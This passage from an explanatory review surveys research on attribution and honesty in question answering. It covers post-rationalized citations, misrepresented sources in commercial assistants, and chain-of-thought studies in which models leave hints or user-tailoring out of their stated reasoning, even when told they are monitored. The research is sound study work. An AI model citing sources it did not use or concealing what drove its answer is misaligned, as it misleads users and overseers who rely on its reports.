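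Other failures came from missing markup. When asked who Fran's son is, the student selected a sentence saying that Fran is the mother of "his [Ebenezer Scrooge's] nephew". The markup identified whose nephew he was but didn't give the nephew's name. Another question asked for the name of a competition that the composer Ravel had entered. The key sentence in the passage says that he "competed for the last time" in 1905, but no phrase in it refers directly to the competition, so there was no obvious place for a note.

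Some questions require evidence from several sentences, such as the question of which country Rakoto Frah's troupe won a gold medal in. Only one sentence mentions the medal, and it doesn't name the country. The markup step runs before the student receives the question, so to cover questions like this it would have to add a location to every event. QuoRef passages already had about 32 notes each, and this would have added many more.

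When the rationale lacked details needed for the answer, the answer step often generated them without evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues say this was not typical, since most rationales entailed the answer. The error is still serious because the user sees an apparently relevant sentence beside an answer it doesn't support.

The markup solved some difficult cases. In a story about three friends, the student expanded "The three" to "[Jason, Daniel, and Mikey]", although the passage never lists the names together. This lets a reader confirm from one sentence who went to the bar.

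### How later work handles these cases

Later research suggests that finding the missing context is harder than adding it to the sentence. In *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) used a language model to generate questions a reader would need answered, find the answers in the paper, and add them in square brackets. The SARI-add score was at most 0.146 when models did all three steps, and 0.527 when people supplied the questions and answers and a model only rewrote the text.

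When evidence is spread over several sentences, one solution is to add more context. Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025), in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, found that resolving references was not enough, so they also had a model merge in related facts from other sentences. On questions that require several facts, rewriting the evidence this way raised F1 from 85.7 to 87.3. Another solution is to let a rationale include more than one span. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained models to cite several short pieces of text. If a sentence gives the date when "the reef" became a World Heritage Site, the system also cites the earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef. The same approach could pair the sentence about Rakoto Frah's medal with the one that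 names the country.

Adding context can make a claim harder to verify, because each added detail must also be checked. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of a claim about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Adding her date of birth would identify her, but a fact-checker might then reject the claim if the source that supports it doesn't mention the date. They recommend choosing the details that sources are most likely to confirm.

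Newer systems also try to avoid inventing context. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present Claimify, a Microsoft system that splits long answers into separate claims for fact-checking. Claimify puts inferred context in brackets. They compare this to markup-and-mask and note that the brackets show readers which content is less reliable. Claimify also sets aside any sentence whose meaning is unclear from its context. A language model judged that the source entailed 99% of the claims Claimify extracted.

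Such high rates are now common. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three newer systems, using two language models as judges. They judged that more than 90% of the extracted claims followed from the source and that more than 90% made sense on their own. But the system whose claims most often made sense on their own sometimes achieved this by adding information that wasn't in the source.

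Copying the context instead of generating it avoids that risk. *Tessera* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attaches the page title, section headings and column headers to each paragraph or table row taken from a web page. This improved answer accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points without giving the model more text to read. It works well for a table row that has lost its headers, but it would not identify "the grieving goddess".

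## Attribution and honesty after the paper, 2022 to 2026

Two months after the markup-and-mask paper appeared, four of its five authors (Andor, Bohnet, Collins and Eisenstein) published *Attributed Question Answering* with a larger group at Google (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022). They dropped the assumption that someone has already found the right passage. Their systems receive only a question and return an answer with a pointer to a Wikipedia paragraph that should support it.

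### An answer with a pointer to its source

The test used 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Five human raters judged whether they could understand all the information in each answer and whether the source fully supported it. An answer counted as attributable to its source if most of its raters said yes to both.

Because human ratings are expensive, Bohnet and colleagues also used an automatic score called AutoAIS. An entailment model estimates the probability that the source entails the question and answer, and a probability of 0.5 or higher counts as a pass. Across whole systems, AutoAIS correlated with the human ratings at 0.96, compared with 0.45 for exact match. AutoAIS was much less reliable on individual answers.

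They compared three designs:

- **Retrieve, then read.** A search step ranks 50 paragraphs, and a smaller model answers from the top one or from all of them.
- **Answer, then look for a source.** PaLM answers from memory, and a search then looks for a paragraph containing that answer.
- **Model as retriever.** PaLM writes both the answer and the address of a Wikipedia page, and BM25 picks a paragraph from the page. Part of PaLM's training data for this consisted of questions generated from decontextualized sentences.

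| System | Exact match | Answers rated attributable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve, then read one paragraph | 41.1 | 65.5% |
| Retrieve, then read 50 paragraphs | 53.3 | 63.3% |
| Answer, then look for a source | 49.5 | 55.6% |
| Model as retriever | 50.1 | 46.0% |

The ratings measure whether a source supports an answer, not whether the answer came from it. When PaLM answers before the search starts, the source can't have influenced the answer, yet raters still accepted more than half of these pairs. The system that reads 50 paragraphs also picks its source after answering, by taking the highest-ranked paragraph that contains the answer. Only the one-paragraph system is built like the 2022 student, with an answer step that sees nothing but the cited evidence. Its attribution score is about the same as the 50-paragraph system's, given standard errors of 1.5 points on each.

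### Support without use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) named this difference in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. They use "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits.

To look for it, they had Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to cite its sources, answer questions from five retrieved passages. They took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the question again. If a model cites what it has used, the addition should not change its citations. But Command R+ now cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it had judged that passage relevant but left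 it uncited, 55% when it had already cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was random.

The 57% is therefore a rate for one kind of planted bait, not the share of all citations that are unfaithful. The test also shows only that citations follow matching words. The model might have taken the answer from the original passage and then attached the wrong citation number.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and, as a control, subtracted how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited that summary.

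Planting words in a relevant but previously uncited passage led the model to cite it 9% to 15% of the time on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 3% of the time on questions about web pages. The control rate is zero in this condition, because the input without the planted words is identical to the original, so the control doesn't explain why these rates are so far below 57%. Two possible reasons are that Wallat and colleagues used a different model and that they counted only the answers in which the planted phrase reappeared.

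Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

### Measuring answers from memory

A more direct test is to change the facts in the passages. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a date or other value throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model gives the new value, it used the passages, and if it gives the old one, it answered from memory. Among answers that give either value, the share giving the old one is essentially the memorization ratio of Longpre and colleagues.

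Six open-weight models answered from memory between 1.2% and 15.7% of the time. The share rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% in the largest. It was also higher when the new value was less plausible. The largest Qwen model answered from memory 8.5% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and 17.6% of the time when they moved them by more than a century.

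The presence of a citation did not indicate whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. Entailment models, the usual automatic check, distinguished the two kinds of answer no better than chance.

Abbas and colleagues attribute this failure to the nature of the check, since a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with its answer. That can't fully explain their own experiment. They had removed the remembered value from every passage, so the cited passage contradicted the answer and a perfect entailment check would have caught the contradiction. The entailment models they used seem to have missed changed dates. Their argument is stronger for ordinary use, where memory and passage usually agree and no check of support could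 reveal which one the model relied on.

They had more success comparing the probability a model gives to the disputed word with and without the passages. This separated the two kinds of answer with an average score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They still consider the method too inaccurate for flagging citations, partly because it detects information already stored in the model, which is not always what the model used to answer.

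### Citations in current assistants

Tests that edit the passages require control over what a model retrieves. Studies of commercial assistants therefore tend to measure whether the cited sources support the answers, and they find that even this support is often missing.

In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten search-connected models from five companies. They used a language model to check 761,495 citations against the cited pages. The answer misrepresented the page in 30.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model, with GPT-5 at 42.3%. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all.

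Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran further tests through the companies' programming interfaces. The citation next to a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Some other claims were supported by citations elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. The assistant may have used these sources without crediting them, which would be the reverse of post-rationalization. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything retrieved, and these were the least accurate.

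Deep-research systems, which search repeatedly and write long reports, have more stages at which errors can enter. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that the share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep-research mode to 97.5% for the worst system tested. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through three open-source systems by comparing each component's output with its input. Components that summarised a single document made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all the results of a search at once made mistakes in 62% of sampled sentences, and the component that assembled the final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them.

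### Does stated reasoning show what drove the answer?

A chain of thought can also omit what influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave models questions containing a hint and checked whether models that used the hint mentioned it in their reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time when it used one.

Newer studies suggest that whether a model acknowledges a hint depends on the kind of hint and on whether one reads the reasoning or the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the final answer didn't. Both did in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. A user who sees only the final answer would miss most of these influences. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that, in every model family it covered, models were less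 likely to acknowledge hints based on social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules.

Whether a model discloses that a hint influenced its answer also depends on how the hint reaches it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built a test called FACE-Eval and ran it on 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. One question concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Information about the user's politics appears either in the user's message or, in the same words, in text returned by a tool such as an email search. When the answer followed the user's politics, every model was less likely to say in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer if the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. A second judge model gave higher disclosure rates throughout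 but found the same pattern, so the differences are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a model's computation leaves things out, and one that omits the hint may still describe steps the answer depended on. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half in some models.

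This is a fair objection to treating the hint test as a general measure of faithfulness, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether a particular hint changed the answer. A pipeline gives that person more information. In the 2022 student, a misleading sentence outside the rationale could affect the answer only by changing which span the student selected or how it marked up the passage, and a user could inspect both.

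Another approach is to train models so that their answers depend more on the reasoning they write. *CRoS* (2026) does this with a reward based on scrambled chains of thought, and reports gains in both accuracy and faithfulness. If those results hold more widely, developers might get some of the benefit of a bottleneck without hiding anything from the model. But the reward only encourages dependence on the written reasoning and doesn't enforce it as a pipeline does.

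### What a bottleneck costs, and who needs one

*Attributed Question Answering* measured the bottleneck's effect on accuracy. Reading one paragraph instead of 50 lowered exact match by 12.2 points, partly because the reader had trained on 50 paragraphs at a time. A reader trained on one paragraph lost only 7.3 points, but raters judged just 58.7% of its answers attributable. The 2022 pipeline had a similar loss in accuracy on QuoRef.

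A partial restriction can have much smaller drawbacks. Hirsch and colleagues told the component that writes AI-Q's final report not to use uncited information, and gave it raw extracts from the sources instead of another component's notes. These changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by 5%, with no loss in the quality of the reports. An instruction is weaker than a bottleneck, since the model can ignore it. Replacing the notes is closer to the 2022 design, because the component then works from text that a reader can find in the source.

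Many users may not need even this much. Bohnet and colleagues value attribution because it lets people see the source and judge how far to trust it. Suppose PaLM gives a date for the first dinosaurs from memory, and a search then finds a reliable paragraph with the same date. The user has good evidence for the answer, even though PaLM produced it before the search. Agreement between a model's memory and a separately retrieved source is some evidence that both are right, so Abbas and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce.

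Their worry is more serious when there are several passages. If two of five passages give the date the model remembers and the other three give another, a system that cites one of the two has found real support but hidden the disagreement. A bottleneck wouldn't prevent this either, because its selection step could pick the same passage.

The origin of an answer matters most when people can't or don't check the source. Wallat and colleagues give legal and medical documents as examples, since judging whether such a text supports a claim can take expertise. In these cases, users trust that the system bases its answers on the sources it cites, and a citation to a source it didn't use misleads them, even if the source supports the answer.

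### Other senses of honesty

The 2022 paper calls a system "honest" if it is built so that the answer step sees only the evidence that the user sees. The more common meaning concerns belief. In a call for research on truthful AI, Evans defines an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes, and a truthful system as one that avoids stating falsehoods. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest when it says so, even though the claim is false. If it says the Earth is round to do better on a science quiz, it is truthful but not honest. He acknowledges that it can be unclear what it means for a language model to believe something.

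A system can be honest about its evidence without being honest about its beliefs, and vice versa. Suppose the markup wrongly reads "The grieving goddess [Ishtar] revived Eshmun", and the student answers "Ishtar" although its pretraining favours Astarte. It has followed its stated evidence, as the 2022 design intends, but arguably hasn't said what it believes. If an end-to-end model instead answers "Astarte" from memory and attaches an irrelevant sentence, it has arguably said what it believes but misstated its evidence.

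Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, combine two requirements that recur in the literature. A model should know what it does and doesn't know, and it should express its knowledge faithfully, whether that knowledge comes from training or from the text in front of it. The usual test of the first requirement is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*,

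P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure the error, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps weighted by group size. If a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at 60% and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

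Calibration alone is not very informative. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to reject. The 2022 student had no way to express doubt about its answer.

### Learning when to search and when to hedge

Eisenstein's later work moved towards this second kind of honesty. In a January 2024 talk at Stanford, *A Distributional View of Trustworthy Natural Language Processing*, he presented three lines of research: "explainability by design", language understanding that is robust to dialect, and reward models that account for uncertainty. The abstract doesn't name the 2022 paper, but "explainability by design" describes it well.

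A year later, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, tried to teach a model when to search and when to admit doubt, without labelling either behaviour. They built a small group of agents from one model, Google's Gemma2-9B. An "asker" with no tools passes a question to two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Each helper can search first or reply at once, and marks its reply as an answer or a hedge. The asker then gives the final answer. In one example, the question is where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One helper searches and answers "Forges de Pompey", the other guesses Australia and hedges, and the asker chooses "Forges de Pompey".

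The whole group receives a single reward,

reward = F1 − δ × (number of searches)

where δ is a small cost. The researchers sampled 32 conversations per question and grouped them by the sequence of actions taken. They chose the sequence with the highest average reward, then trained the model on the best conversation that followed it. Averaging makes it harder for a lucky guess to enter the training data. The filter in the 2022 paper had no such protection, since one correct pair of answers was enough for PaLM's rationale to pass.

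A simplified game shows why the reward should encourage honest signals. Each of two helpers either searches and answers confidently, or guesses and hedges. A search gives the right answer with probability α₁ for the first helper and α₂ for the second, where α₁ is larger, and a guess is right with probability β. The asker believes the more confident helper and picks at random when they are equally confident. Suppose α₁ = 0.8, α₂ = 0.4, β = 0.3 and δ = 0.05.

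If both search, the asker is right 60% of the time and each helper earns 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The weaker helper can raise its reward to 0.8 by hedging, because the asker then relies on the stronger one. If only the weaker helper searches, the stronger can raise its reward from 0.4 to 0.55 by searching too. If neither searches, the stronger can raise its reward from 0.3 to 0.75 by searching. The only stable outcome is for the helper with the better tool to search and the other to hedge. When the tools are about equally good, there can be two stable outcomes, and the asker can no longer tell from the helpers' confidence which one is more reliable.

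After training, the researchers tested the model without other agents to ask. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, the trained model used PubMed search for 23% of questions, down from 98% before training, when it had only a prompt. Its F1 barely changed, going from 0.577 to 0.568. With Wikipedia search, which was unsuitable for these questions, F1 rose from 0.423 to 0.538. On EntityQuestions, a dataset about less common subjects that was not used in training, searching less lowered the F1 of the model with Wikipedia search from 0.521 to 0.434.

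Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether calibration improved because the helpers had an incentive to signal their confidence. In one version of the training, they told the asker which helper had sent each reply. The asker could then learn to trust the PubMed helper on medical questions whatever its stated confidence, so the helpers had less reason to hedge honestly. Accuracy hardly changed, but the model became noticeably worse at telling which questions it could answer. This is good evidence that the model learned to hedge because hedging was useful to the group.

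Training directly on labels for the best action gave slightly better calibration on the original datasets, but it made the model search too little on EntityQuestions, where its F1 with Wikipedia was 6.1 points lower than under group training. Both methods need gold answers to calculate rewards or labels, and the experiments covered only short factual questions and one model. Group training teaches the model to signal doubt, but the reward does not require its answer to come from the text it has retrieved, so the evidence problem remains.
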